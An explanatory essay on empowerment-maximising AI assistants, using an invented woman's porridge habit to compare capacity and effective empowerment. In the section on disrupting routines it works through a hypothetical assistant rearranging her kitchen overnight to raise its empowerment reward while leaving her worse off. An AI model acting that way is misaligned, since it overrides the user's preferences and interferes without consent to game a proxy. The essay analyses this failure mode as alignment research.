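# Habits and routines under AI assistants that maximise human empowerment

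## Habits, empowerment and the assistant that maximises it

Ines makes the same porridge every morning. She tips oats, milk and a pinch of salt into a pan and stirs while the radio news plays. Anyone who had watched her for a week could predict tomorrow's breakfast. Psychologists would probably call this a habit. Researchers in one branch of artificial intelligence also describe it as a part of the day when a person's actions carry almost no information and, on some measures, the person therefore has almost no control.

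Those measures matter because some researchers propose to train AI assistants on them. They want to maximise *empowerment*, the influence that a person's actions have on the future, measured in bits. An *empowerment assistant* is an AI system that learns to raise a person's empowerment instead of inferring and serving the person's goals. Ines is an invented case, and her breakfast is deliberately dull and predictable because what such an assistant would do about it is less obvious than it seems.

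### What makes the porridge a habit

Wood and Rünger (2016) trace habits to repetition in their review of the field, *Psychology of Habit*. A person who keeps giving the same response in the same setting comes to associate the two in memory, and the setting can then trigger the response without a fresh decision. This learned association is the habit, and the *cue* is whatever feature of the setting triggers it: a place, a time, another person, or the previous action in a sequence. In Wood and Rünger's example, someone who makes coffee every day sees the filter and then measures out the grounds so often that the sight of the filter comes to prompt the measuring. For Ines, the pan on the ring may prompt the oats, and the kitchen doorway may prompt the pan.

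In the review's definition, recurring cues activate habits, and habits are insensitive to short-term changes in what the person wants or what the action brings. A popcorn study shows both features. In a local cinema, moviegoers with a strong habit of eating popcorn at films ate more of it than those with a weak habit, even when the popcorn was stale and they disliked it. People with equally strong cinema habits ate little of the stale popcorn when they watched music videos in a campus meeting room.

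The same test would work on Ines. If she has arranged to meet a friend for breakfast at nine but still finds herself holding the milk at half past seven, she has a habit. If instead she considers eggs and toast every morning and chooses porridge again, she has no habit, however many mornings she does this. She does have a *routine*, a broader term for a sequence of actions that someone repeats in much the same order and setting, automatically or on purpose.

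Frequency is a poor substitute for either test, though researchers often have to rely on it. Studies that predict behaviour usually measure habit strength by the number of past performances. Some evidence supports this. Wood and Rünger cite a meta-analysis of 64 studies in which people's intentions predicted occasional actions, such as getting a flu shot, better than actions that people can repeat regularly, such as wearing a seat belt, as one would expect if cues had come to trigger the regular ones. But a pattern across many people and actions cannot show whether one particular woman decides on her breakfast. The same caution applies to the often-quoted finding that over 40% of everyday actions recur almost daily, usually in the same setting, because that figure counts repetitions.

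*Automaticity* is also wider than habit, since it covers any response that runs without deliberate control. Ines's mouth may water at the smell of warm milk, which is automatic but is classical conditioning rather than habit. Priming, in which a word or picture makes a goal or idea more active in the mind, is automatic too, but it can bring on a range of responses, while a habit brings on one specific, well-practised action.

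An information-theoretic formula leaves out most of these distinctions. It uses what Ines does, how probable that was, and what resulted, but has no term for how the action came about. Her porridge gets the same score whether she has it from habit or decides on it afresh, provided the probabilities and consequences are the same.

### Coins and light switches

*Entropy* measures how unpredictable something is. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit before it lands, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of zero. A bent coin that comes up heads nine times in ten has about 0.47 bits, because someone who always guesses heads will usually be right. In *Empowerment*, an introduction to the subject, Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) describe entropy as the average surprise at seeing the outcome.

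*Mutual information* is the average number of bits by which learning one thing reduces your uncertainty about another. Suppose Ines tosses a fair coin to decide whether to put the kitchen light switch up or down. If the wiring is sound, seeing the switch removes the one bit of uncertainty about whether the light is on, so the mutual information between switch and light is one bit. If someone cuts the wire, the mutual information drops to zero. If a loose contact produces the wrong result one time in ten, seeing the switch leaves about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the mutual information is about 0.53 bits.

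Mutual information does not by itself establish influence, because it is symmetric. Observing a light gives you as much information about its switch as observing the switch gives you about the light. Two lamps on the same timer also share information, although neither controls the other. Salge and colleagues therefore define influence by intervention. To test whether the switch influences the light, you set the switch yourself, regardless of what else is happening in the house, and then observe the light.

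Now suppose Ines stops tossing coins and leaves the switch up every day. The wiring is as good as before, but the mutual information between switch and light is now zero, because everyone already knows the switch is up and learns nothing new by seeing it. *Channel capacity* does not depend on her actual behaviour. The "channel" here is the connection from actions to outcomes, and its capacity is the largest mutual information that any pattern of switch-flipping could produce. For a working switch, the capacity is one bit, whether Ines flips it every hour or never touches it.

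The porridge habit is like a switch that someone always leaves up. Whether it counts as a loss of control depends first on which of the two quantities a researcher uses.

### From bacteria to assistants

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, defined an agent's empowerment as the capacity of the channel from its actions to what it later senses. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, included a person's empowerment in an assistant's training reward and tested a simplified version with people playing a computer game. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, replaced the capacity with the information that a person's actions carry given how the person actually behaves. They call this *effective empowerment*, and the older quantity can be called *capacity empowerment*. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM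 Agents to Empower Humans*, applied effective empowerment to language models that help people write code.

Klyubin and colleagues were looking for a single measure that could underlie many particular kinds of advantage, such as sugar around a bacterium, social status for a chimpanzee or money in a person's bank account. They were not thinking of assistants. Players of the board game Othello had found that it helps to keep many moves open, and Klyubin and colleagues saw the same thing in the other cases, where each advantage makes it possible to do more. Salge and colleagues illustrate the point with a corkscrew. Most people would rather own one than not, and they can say so with no bottle in the house and without having imagined their whole lives with and without it.

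In a world without chance, capacity empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. An early illustration puts an agent in a grid maze where it can step north, east, south or west, or stay put. On open floor it can be in any of five squares after one move, which makes about 2.3 bits. At the end of a blind corridor it can only stay or back out, which makes one bit. The researcher chooses how far ahead to look and which states count as different. In an example from Klyubin and colleagues, turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right if one includes what the reader feels and sees on the way, but not if only the visible page matters. Similarly, porridge with raisins and porridge without are one outcome or two depending on how much detail the description of breakfast includes.

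Empowerment appealed to assistant researchers because it is defined without reference to goals. Assistants are more usually designed to watch a person, infer what the person wants, and help with that. Myers and colleagues point out that people act suboptimally, do not always know their own goals, and change their minds, and that an assistant that optimises a slightly wrong guess can do real damage. They compare an assistant that maximises empowerment to a good parent, who equips a child to make its own choices and does not pick the outcome.

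Du and colleagues illustrate the problem with a robot that operates four doors for a person heading to door C. A robot that tries to guess the destination picks B and opens the wrong door. A robot that raises the person's empowerment opens both B and C. It leaves A shut because the person could not fit through it, and D because it leads to the same place as C.

They then ran the comparison in simulation, with a simple simulated person surrounded by heavy blocks on all four sides and an assistant that could move the blocks.

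| What the assistant worked from | Person reached the goal | Mean steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Two candidate goals, the true one among them | 100% | 2.57 |
| Two candidate goals, the true one missing | 55% | 3.3 |
| Every square as a candidate goal | 50% | 2.27 |
| Empowerment, no candidate goals | 100% | 4.8 |

The assistant sometimes failed because it was mistaken or unsure about the destination and pushed a block on top of it. The person then stood next to the block and waited, which gave the assistant no further evidence, so nothing changed until time ran out. An empowerment assistant would have moved the block, because the block reduced the number of places the person could go. Du and colleagues conclude from this that goal inference is the better method when the list of possible goals is short and correct, and that empowerment is worth using, despite its slower route, when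 the list is long or wrong.

That makes breakfast an awkward case for the idea. After a month in her kitchen, an assistant could predict what Ines will do at half past seven better than almost anything else about her, so the usual complaint against goal inference, that people are hard to read, has little force there. It still has some force because predictable behaviour can be a bad guide to what people like, as it was for the people with the stale popcorn.

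### Would the assistant count the porridge against her?

Ellis and colleagues write that a programmer typing boilerplate, the standard lines that nearly every program needs, has low empowerment, because the actions are easy to predict and so carry little information about what comes next. By that reasoning, Ines also has low empowerment while she measures out the oats for her porridge. An assistant trained to maximise this measure might treat her routine as a lack of control and try to disrupt it, by hiding the oats or repeatedly suggesting shakshuka. It might instead make the porridge itself, leaving her free to do something less predictable, or it might do nothing.

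Capacity empowerment gives no immediate ground for complaint. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, stress that the behaviour that achieves the capacity is used to score a situation, not to model what the person will do. If Ines could cook eggs, that option counts whether or not she ever cooks them. Effective empowerment does depend on what she does, so it gives more support to the suspicion. But a low score alone does not give the assistant a reason to interfere. The assistant must also be able to do something that would raise the score, and it matters greatly to Ines whether that would change her options or her behaviour.

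No experiment published by early December 2026 appears to have tested an empowerment assistant on people's daily routines, so any answer has to rely on indirect evidence. The formulas are the strongest evidence because what they reward can be worked out exactly, at least for an assistant that really does maximise them. Working systems use approximations. In their tests with human players, Du and colleagues replaced the capacity with a measure of how widely a handful of random simulated futures spread out, and Ellis and colleagues use a language model's estimate of how likely a piece of text is. A result about the exact quantity may not hold for either approximation.

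Tests of trained assistants are few and short. Du and colleagues had 20 people steer a simulated lunar lander with a software copilot, and successful landings rose from 17% to 33% when the copilot's reward included the empowerment term. Myers and colleagues tested their assistant with simulated people in a grid and in the cooking game Overcooked, and list the lack of real humans as a limitation. Ellis and colleagues had 18 programmers use two coding assistants for 15 minutes each, and 78% preferred the one trained for empowerment. These results are encouraging for assistance with a task, but they provide very little evidence about routines. Wood and Rünger describe habit formation as slow and incremental, and 15 minutes is too short to form or lose a habit.

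*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found that severe forms of disempowerment were rare in percentage terms but common enough in absolute numbers to worry about. The study uses "disempowerment" in its everyday sense rather than measuring empowerment in bits, and the assistants in it were not trained to maximise anyone's empowerment.

Habit research, unlike the other work, studies people with real habits in real settings, and it can show how breaking a routine harms or helps them. Its participants had no empowerment-maximising assistant, so applying its findings on popcorn and seat belts to Ines's porridge is an inference.

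## How much control a routine scores under each formula

Suppose Ines can make four breakfasts: porridge, eggs, toast and shakshuka. Each leaves the table looking different, and none ever goes wrong. Capacity empowerment counts all four, however rarely she makes them. Effective empowerment depends on how likely she is to choose each one, so it is zero if she is certain to choose porridge.

### The two formulas

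In a situation s, capacity empowerment is

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

Here A is the action, S′ is the state that follows it, and I is the mutual information between them. The vertical bar means the observer already knows the situation s. The maximum is over every probability distribution p(a) on the available actions.

Salge and colleagues point out that even an agent that seeks out high-capacity situations does not choose its actions from the distribution that achieves the maximum capacity. It works out how it could affect the world, then goes where it could affect it most. To look several steps ahead, they replace the single action with a sequence of actions that the agent fixes in advance.

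The formula for effective empowerment in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* has no maximum in it:

E(π_H, π_R) = the expected value of I(a₀; s⁺ | s₀) + γ I(a₁; s⁺ | s₁) + γ² I(a₂; s⁺ | s₂) + …

In this formula, π_H is the person's *policy*, the probabilities with which she takes each action in each situation, and π_R is the assistant's. The state s⁺ lies a random number of steps after the action, most often one. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later terms count for less and also sets how far ahead s⁺ tends to lie.

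Myers and colleagues write that much earlier work had measured "the highest possible empowerment that could be achieved under some policy". They measure present behaviour instead, partly because an assistant can collect samples of what a person does, but not of what she would do under a more powerful policy she has never followed.

The distinction between capacity and effective empowerment predates empowerment assistants. *The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Philippe Capdepuy's 2011 doctoral thesis and illustrates it with a hiker on a mountain. The hiker gains capacity by climbing to a peak from which many trails lead down. Effective empowerment is high when the hiker takes different trails on different occasions. A hiker who climbs the peak every Sunday and always comes down by the north path has high capacity but no effective empowerment.

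### Four breakfasts

Since nothing goes wrong in this kitchen, anyone who sees the table knows what Ines did. The mutual information between action and outcome is then the entropy of her choice, which is the sum of −p log₂ p over the four breakfasts. That sum is largest when all four are equally likely. It then equals log₂ 4, or 2 bits, which is the capacity for anyone in that kitchen.

The simplest way to calculate effective empowerment is to take one morning and look at the table straight afterwards, which amounts to setting γ to zero. Ellis and colleagues make the same simplification for their coding assistant.

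| How Ines chooses | Capacity empowerment | Effective empowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Each breakfast 25% of the time | 2 bits | 2 bits |
| Porridge 70%, each other breakfast 10% | 2 bits | 1.36 bits |
| Porridge 97%, each other breakfast 1% | 2 bits | 0.24 bits |
| Porridge every time | 2 bits | 0 bits |

In the 97% row, a porridge morning carries only 0.04 bits because it is so expected, while a morning with eggs carries 6.64. Weighted by how often they happen, the porridge mornings contribute 0.04 bits to the average and the other three breakfasts together contribute 0.20. More than four fifths of her score therefore comes from the three mornings in a hundred on which she breaks her routine.

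Those figures for single mornings matter because learning systems usually receive their reward one action at a time. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) derives such a reward for an agent that tries to raise its own empowerment. The reward is the logarithm of the action's probability given the outcome, minus the logarithm of its probability beforehand. In Ines's kitchen the outcome always reveals the action, so the less likely the action was beforehand, the larger the reward.

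Restoring the discount factor changes the size of the scores. Suppose that half the time the state s⁺ comes after the washing-up, when the kitchen looks the same whatever she ate. Every score in the table, including capacity, then halves, because half the observations carry no information about breakfast. Adding up many similar mornings multiplies everyone's effective score again by the same factor, but the woman who never varies still scores zero whatever the discount factor.

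Random behaviour reaches the full capacity here only because the four breakfasts lead to four different outcomes. Jung, Polani and Stone (2012), in *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems*, consider an agent with 100 actions, 99 of which have the same effect. Suppose these are 99 ways to stir the same porridge and one way to boil an egg. Someone who chooses among them uniformly at random makes porridge almost every day, and the mutual information between her actions and their outcomes is less than a tenth of a bit. The capacity is one bit, which she would reach by boiling an egg half the time. Jung, Polani and Stone give this as a reason to prefer capacity to plain mutual information for finding situations that offer real choices.

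### Why a predictable action cannot score

The link between predictability and a low score does not depend on the tidy kitchen. Mutual information is symmetric, so one can write it from the side of the action:

I(A; S⁺ | s) = H(A | s) − H(A | S⁺, s)

H(A | s) is the uncertainty about what the person will do, given the situation. H(A | S⁺, s) is the uncertainty that remains about what she did once the outcome is known. When the actions are separate options, as breakfasts are, an entropy can never be negative, so the subtraction can only lower the total. It follows that

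I(A; S⁺ | s) ≤ H(A | s)

The derivation applies to any action, whatever the person's reasons for taking it. An action's effective empowerment cannot exceed the uncertainty about whether she will take it, however powerful the action is and however much depends on it. For example, a surgeon who makes the correct incision every time scores no more than Ines does with her porridge.

The two sides are equal when the outcome reveals the action completely, as it does in the kitchen. Otherwise the score is lower than the entropy, sometimes much lower. Random presses on a keypad with a dead battery have high entropy but no influence on the outcome. Low entropy therefore guarantees a low score, but high entropy does not guarantee a high one.

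Ellis and colleagues rely on this upper bound because they cannot observe a programmer's true policy. They approximate the bound with their language model's estimate of how likely a piece of text is. They call the approximation rough but good enough in practice for choosing which text to complete. It is safe to use for boilerplate, because truly predictable text has low effective empowerment. It is less reliable for identifying which unpredictable keystrokes give the programmer any control.

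Because of the bound, new options may also leave a score unchanged. If someone gives Ines a waffle iron, she can make five breakfasts and her capacity rises from 2 bits to 2.32. But if she keeps choosing as before, with porridge 97% of the time, her effective empowerment stays at 0.24 bits. Improving the kitchen can't raise it unless her choices become less predictable.

### An umbrella when it rains

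The results so far depend on the s after the vertical bar, which is the situation the observer already knows. Suppose it rains on three mornings in ten, and Ines takes an umbrella exactly when it rains. Once the observer knows the weather, her action is certain, so its entropy is zero on both wet and dry mornings. Her effective empowerment is therefore zero in any weather, even though she responds to the weather about as well as she could.

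A neighbour who tosses a coin to decide whether to take an umbrella scores a full bit, provided that going out with one and without one count as different outcomes. He scores this even though he gets wet on half of all rainy mornings.

Ines's responsiveness is measured by a different quantity, the mutual information between situations and actions. For her umbrella it is 0.88 bits, the entropy of the weather. Psychologists and computer scientists call this quantity *policy complexity* and use it to measure the mental effort of fitting actions to situations. It does not count towards her empowerment. Belikov gives a similar example of an agent that always turns left in one room and right in another. Its actions carry a lot of information about which room it is in but, once the room is known, almost none about where it goes next.

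So the penalty is for predictability, whether or not the action is a habit. A habit can even earn a high score if the description of the situation leaves out its cue. Suppose Ines automatically reaches for her phone whenever it buzzes, and it buzzes at irregular times. Her reaching is perfectly predictable if the description includes the buzzes, but if it omits them, her reaching appears unpredictable and earns a positive score.

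A routine's score can depend entirely on how the situation is described. Suppose Ines rotates four breakfasts in a fixed order. If the description includes yesterday's breakfast, today's is certain and she scores zero. If it includes only that she is in the kitchen at half past seven, all four look equally likely and she scores 2 bits. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* includes the full history of states and the person's past actions in the situation for its proofs, so a strict rotation scores zero there, as does any other routine that an observer could work out given enough time.

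Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, reach a similar result by asking how preferences affect control. They distinguish potential from actual empowerment, a distinction close to the one between capacity and effective empowerment. A footballer with the ball has much potential empowerment over where it goes next. In front of an open goal, the wish to score leaves one option, so the player's actual empowerment shrinks.

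Wilson and colleagues' main example is a small maze. One side arm holds cheese and the other an electric shock, at random, and an agent that enters either arm is stuck there. A third spot, the cue, shows which arm has the cheese. The agent starts with a capacity of 1 bit because it has three moves but cannot yet predict any difference between left and right. After it visits the cue, it has three distinguishable moves and about 1.58 bits. In either arm it has zero. An agent that likes cheese does best to go to the cue and then to the cheese, and since it always does so, its actual empowerment is zero throughout. This is the same score as Ines gets at her stove, even though the agent is not acting from habit but gathering information and using it correctly to get what it wants. Wilson and colleagues use the potential version for their own analysis because they consider the actual one too narrow.

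### When the observer does not know what she wants

In both the maze and umbrella examples, the observer knows everything that could influence what the person does. Real observers usually do not know what someone wants on a given morning. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues model this by treating the person's goal as a random quantity hidden from the observer. In the basic case, the goal is equally likely to be any of N candidates.

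Their new measure is *goal revelation*, the mutual information between the goal and everything that subsequently happens. It is the number of bits that an observer could learn, on average, about what the person was after. They prove that it fits into a chain:

floor from attainment ≤ goal revelation ≤ directed information ≤ capacity empowerment

*Directed information* measures the influence of actions on later states. At each step, it measures how much information the person's actions so far give about the next state, given the states already seen, and it sums this over all steps. Ordinary mutual information between the whole sequences of actions and states would also count the person's reactions to events. Ines's umbrella is evidence that it is raining, for example, but she has no influence on the rain. Like effective empowerment, directed information depends on how the person actually behaves,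 and the two are equal for a single breakfast.

The right-hand inequality holds because the capacity is a maximum over possible behaviours, including her actual one. The middle inequality holds because her goal can affect the world only through what she does, so revelation cannot exceed directed information. The lower bound on the left depends on how reliably she would attain each candidate goal if she pursued it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues derive it by imagining an observer who guesses her goal from the result. The more often she gets what she wants, the more often that guess is right, and the less uncertainty about her goal can remain.

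None of their examples concerns a habit, but the chain is easy to work through for breakfast. In this example, Ines is equally likely to want any of the four breakfasts each morning.

| What she does | Floor | Goal revelation | Directed information | Capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Makes what she wants | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Makes what she wants, but one time in ten makes porridge regardless | 1.50 | 1.63 | 1.98 | 2 |
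| Makes porridge, whatever she wants | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Picks at random, whatever she wants | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |

All figures are in bits. In the second row, the porridge habit intrudes on one morning in ten. On some of those mornings she wanted porridge anyway, so she gets the breakfast she wants 92.5% of the time. An observer who guesses her wish from the breakfast on the table is right equally often, and an error rate of 7.5% can leave at most 0.50 bits of doubt out of 2, which gives the floor of 1.50. The intrusions reduce goal revelation by 0.37 bits. Directed information hardly falls, because the intrusions are unpredictable and add back 0.35 bits, a kind of contribution that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call goal-blind influence.

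The third row is the pure habit. Her actions are the same under every goal, so they reveal nothing about what she wants. The bottom row makes it awkward to use directed information, or effective empowerment, as a measure of control, because a woman who gets exactly the breakfast she wants every day has the same 2 bits as one who ignores her own wishes and picks at random.

Now suppose that Ines tells the observer each evening what she would like in the morning. In the top row, her score falls from 2 bits to zero because her breakfast is now certain, although she eats just what she ate before. The random picker keeps her full score. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove more generally that if a person pursues each goal in a fixed way, her actions generate no directed information once the observer knows the goal, so they score nothing.

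They infer that "maximising directed information and pursuing a goal are opposite activities", since maximising directed information needs randomness, which pursuing a goal tends to eliminate. That seems right for a single known goal, but too strong in general. In the top row of the table, Ines pursues her goals perfectly and also reaches the maximum, because her changing wishes provide all the variety the formula rewards. The two conflict when her wishes are steady or the observer can predict them, and both are common in someone with a breakfast routine.

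A person can achieve their goals without revealing them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that if a hundred goals lead to only two kinds of behaviour, watching the person can reveal at most one bit about which goal they have. A routine is the extreme case, where every goal leads to the same behaviour. If the goals are different breakfasts, most of them go unmet. But Ines may want something quick one morning, something cheap the next, and something warm or filling on others, and porridge is all four. Her routine then satisfies every goal she has and still reveals none of them. The table's floor does not cover this case, because it requires goals that exclude one another. A second floor in the same paper allows goals to overlap. It is correctly zero here, because someone who made porridge without any thought of her goals would have matched her perfect success rate.

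Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 50,000 random one-step situations with eight actions and five possible outcomes, each of which was also a candidate goal. Capacity averaged 0.585 bits and goal revelation 0.497, so goal-directed behaviour used 85% of the capacity. But when they compared 50 situations at a time, the same one scored highest on both measures only 57.8% of the time. The simulated people had no habits, always chose the action most likely to bring about the current goal, and could want any of the outcomes. The share would probably be smaller in a life with more routine or more outcomes that nobody cares about.

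*Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* also relies on hidden goals to connect its formula to what people want. Myers and colleagues assume that the person chooses better actions more often, that her possible rewards are spread evenly over all the states of the world, and that any state can eventually come about. They then show that, for a long enough horizon, the square root of effective empowerment is at most a constant times the average reward she obtains. This bound gives a reason to value a high score but no reason to worry about a low one, because a score of zero is compatible with any level of reward, including the highest.

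### An equation that fails for habits

Myers and colleagues also offer a geometrical picture of their measure, and for a person with habits it is wrong. For each action the person might take, they consider the probabilities of the future states that would follow, and they treat each such set of probabilities as a point. The average of the points, weighted by how often the person takes each action, is a centre. Their Remark 3.1 states that the mutual information equals the distance from the centre to the furthest point:

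I(a; s⁺ | s) = max over a of D( ρ(s⁺ | s, a) ‖ ρ(s⁺ | s) )

ρ stands for the probabilities of future states, after a particular action on the left of the double bar and on average on the right. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures in bits how badly one set of probabilities describes outcomes that follow another. It is zero when the two sets are the same and larger the more they differ, though it is not a distance in the everyday sense.

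The remark takes the maximum of these divergences, but in the standard identity, mutual information is their mean, weighted by the probability of each action. Ji and colleagues write effective empowerment as this weighted mean. It equals the maximum only if every action the person ever takes has the maximum divergence from the centre.

That condition holds for someone whose behaviour achieves the capacity. If Ines picks among the four breakfasts at random, each is 2 bits from the centre, so the mean and the maximum are both 2. If she has porridge 97% of the time, porridge is only 0.04 bits from the centre and each of the others is 6.64 bits away, so the mean is 0.24 and the maximum is more than 27 times as large. If she always has porridge, the mean is zero, but the maximum is infinite because the centre gives eggs a probability of zero even though she could still make them.

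The equation still fails in an imperfect kitchen, although the right side is no longer infinite. Suppose each attempt at a breakfast succeeds 97% of the time and turns into each of the others 1% of the time. For the woman who always attempts porridge, the left side is still zero and the right side is about 6.3 bits. Taking the maximum only over actions she sometimes performs would fix the equation for her, since both sides would be zero, but not for the woman who has eggs one morning in a hundred.

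The two sides move in opposite directions as the porridge habit strengthens. When the probability of choosing porridge rises from 25% to 97% to 100%, effective empowerment falls from 2 bits to 0.24 to 0, while the maximum divergence rises from 2 bits to 6.64 to infinity. Anyone who treated the remark as generally true and calculated the right-hand side would conclude that the most rigid routine gives the most control.

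In later work, Ji, Myers and colleagues prove a correct form of the equation. Capacity empowerment equals a radius, which is the greatest divergence of any reachable future from the best possible centre. They take the maximum over behaviour before equating empowerment with this radius. At that maximum, the centre is the person's own average, and all the behaviours in use lie at the same distance from it. Neither is guaranteed when behaviour is not at the maximum.

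The mistake does little damage to the assistant that Myers and colleagues built. Its training reward estimates the logarithm of a probability ratio, and the average of that logarithm over observed behaviour is the mutual information, as it should be. Their theorem about reward does not rely on the mistaken remark either. But a higher score does not mean that a person can reach a wider range of futures. Capacity measures that range. If Ines has porridge every morning, her effective empowerment is zero, and it would stay at zero even if eggs, toast and shakshuka all became impossible.

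## Why an assistant might disrupt a routine

If Ines's effective empowerment at half past seven could not exceed 0.24 bits, an assistant that maximises it would do best to leave her breakfast routine unchanged and look for improvements at other times of day.

An assistant can raise a person's effective empowerment by making their actions matter more, for example by mending a cooker whose dial works only half the time, which most people would call help. It can also raise effective empowerment by making the person less predictable. In Ines's kitchen, each breakfast she might make already leaves a different result on the table, so making her less predictable is the only way left to raise her score.

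### How the assistant learns its reward

The training method in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* has the name Empowerment via Successor Representations, or ESR. It never works out the probabilities in the formula directly. Instead it trains three neural networks, each of which turns its input into a list of numbers called a representation:

- φ(s, a_R, a_H) represents the situation, the assistant's action and the person's action.
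- φ′(s, a_R) represents the situation and the assistant's action, and leaves out what the person did.
- ψ(s⁺) represents a later state.

The method compares two representations by taking their inner product, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. Training makes this number large for a recorded moment and the state that came later. The method draws a batch of these pairs. For each moment, the networks must pick out the state that followed it from all the later states in the batch, and they must also match each later state to its moment. The penalty for errors is called a *contrastive loss* because the networks learn from the contrast between true pairs and false ones.

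Once the networks have learned this well, the inner products equal two logarithms, apart from constants:

φ · ψ = log [ P(s⁺ | s, a_R, a_H) / P(s⁺) ]

φ′ · ψ = log [ P(s⁺ | s, a_R) / P(s⁺) ]

Subtracting the second line from the first cancels P(s⁺), the overall frequency of the later state. What remains is the assistant's reward:

r = (φ − φ′) · ψ = log [ P(s⁺ | s, a_R, a_H) / P(s⁺ | s, a_R) ]

The assistant's reward is the difference between two inner products. It compares how likely the outcome was given what the person did with how likely it was anyway, and its average is the mutual information between the person's action and the outcome. Suppose a bowl of porridge is on Ines's table in 5% of all recorded states. On a porridge morning, the first inner product is log₂(1/0.05), or 4.32 bits, because her action made porridge certain. The second is log₂(0.97/0.05), or 4.28 bits, because porridge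 was already 97% likely. The reward is therefore 0.04 bits, compared with 6.64 bits on a morning when she has eggs.

The assistant then learns by reinforcement learning, trying actions and repeating those that lead to more reward. It acts at random at first, records what happens, updates the three networks and its own policy, and repeats the cycle. It also learns to act now for later rewards. When Myers and colleagues removed that ability, so that the assistant took whichever action gave the most immediate reward, it did far worse in their gridworld. An assistant with foresight could move the oats at night and receive the reward in the morning.

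The networks learn only from what Ines has done. If she makes porridge every morning, the records contain no example of what follows when she makes eggs, so the first network's output for eggs is a guess. Even if she chose porridge only 97% of the time, she would have a 40% chance of making nothing else for 30 mornings in a row. An assistant with a month of such records would estimate her score as zero and could not distinguish her from someone with no eggs in the house.

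An assistant that experiments does not have this gap in its knowledge of its own actions. If it begins by acting at random, it will eventually put the oats in the wrong cupboard, and the records will then include a morning when Ines did something else.

### Moving the oats

Suppose that the assistant can either leave the kitchen as it is or move everything overnight. A habit links an action to a cue, so the assistant can disrupt Ines's porridge habit without persuading her, just by moving the pan off the ring and the oats away from it. Suppose that she then picks a breakfast at random. Porridge is worth 1 to her, each of the other breakfasts is worth 0.6, and having to decide subtracts 0.1.

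If the assistant leaves the kitchen alone, she gets porridge, worth 1, on 97% of mornings and something worth 0.6 on the other 3%, which averages 0.99. After the move she gets 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.70, less 0.1 for deciding, which leaves 0.60. For comparison, suppose she thinks about the choice after the move and chooses porridge 70% of the time, or suppose instead that the assistant throws out everything except the oats, milk and salt.

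| What happens | Capacity empowerment | Effective empowerment | Value to Ines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen left alone | 2 bits | 0.24 bits | 0.99 |
| Everything moved, she picks at random | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0.60 |
| Everything moved, she picks porridge 70% of the time | 2 bits | 1.36 bits | 0.78 |
| Only porridge left in the house | 0 bits | 0 bits | 1.00 |

An assistant that maximises effective empowerment would move everything. It gains 1.76 bits if Ines picks at random and 1.12 bits if she thinks first, but she is worse off in both cases. An assistant that maximises capacity has no preference among the first three rows, because Ines could make all four breakfasts in each.

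This behaviour is derived using invented values, and nobody has observed it in an assistant. Someone bored with porridge might also welcome the change. The move raises her score only if it changes her behaviour. If she finds the oats and eats porridge as reliably as before, her score stays at 0.24 bits. If she loses the old habit and forms a new one in the new layout, her score rises and then falls again, which gives the assistant the same reason to move everything a second time.

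In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) used a reward that penalises routines even more directly. They wanted an assistant that increases another agent's choices, and one of their three measures of this, *immediate choice*, is the entropy of that agent's policy in its current situation. They justify this measure by assuming that different actions always lead to different states, which is true in Ines's kitchen. An assistant with this reward would receive more when a person is undecided than when she knows what she wants.

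### A guarantee that does not reach breakfast

The theorem that links effective empowerment to reward seems to rule out the kitchen result. Myers and colleagues state it as

√E ≤ (β/e) × J

E is effective empowerment over a long horizon. J is the reward the person obtains, averaged over all the goals she might have, on a scale from 0 to 1. β describes how consistently she picks better actions. The probability that she takes an action is proportional to e (about 2.718) raised to the power of β times the action's value, so at β = 0 she picks at random, and at a high β she nearly always takes the best action. Researchers call such a person noisily rational. For any given β, a high score on the left guarantees a high reward on the right. Yet Ines's breakfast is worse after the move, even though her score is perfect.

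The theorem and the kitchen calculation give different results because they use different time horizons. The theorem holds only if the discount factor is close enough to 1, and the kitchen calculation sets it to zero. Today's breakfast has no effect of its own on the very distant future, so it can be informative about that future only by revealing what Ines wants, which continues to shape what she does. The proof shows that her actions can reveal much about her wants only if she strongly favours better actions, which also earns her more reward. Someone who picks at random reveals nothing about her wants. Since J cannot exceed 1, the theorem caps her score at (β/e)², which shrinks to zero along with β, whereas an assistant that considers only this morning's table gives her the full 2 bits.

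The theorem sets no threshold for how close to 1 the discount factor must be. In the gridworld, Myers and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9, which puts the later state ten steps ahead on average. If each step is a minute, that is ten minutes ahead, when the bowl is still in the sink.

The theorem's other assumptions fit habits badly. It assumes that possible rewards are evenly spread, so that every outcome is equally likely to be the person's favourite, but Ines already has a favourite. It also assumes that the person is noisily rational and so responds to the value of an action, but a habit continues when that value drops, as it did for the people who ate stale popcorn. The assumption that any state can eventually come about causes the least trouble of the three in a kitchen, but not over a whole life.

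Ji and colleagues have since proved a related bound for capacity, which they call potential empowerment. They consider an agent that learns its goal and then picks the behaviour from its repertoire that serves the goal best. If the possible goals are not biased towards any state, the agent's average reward is at least a fixed fraction of the information that its repertoire carries about the future. But when the goals are biased towards some states, a situation can have arbitrarily high empowerment and give the agent almost no help in achieving those goals.

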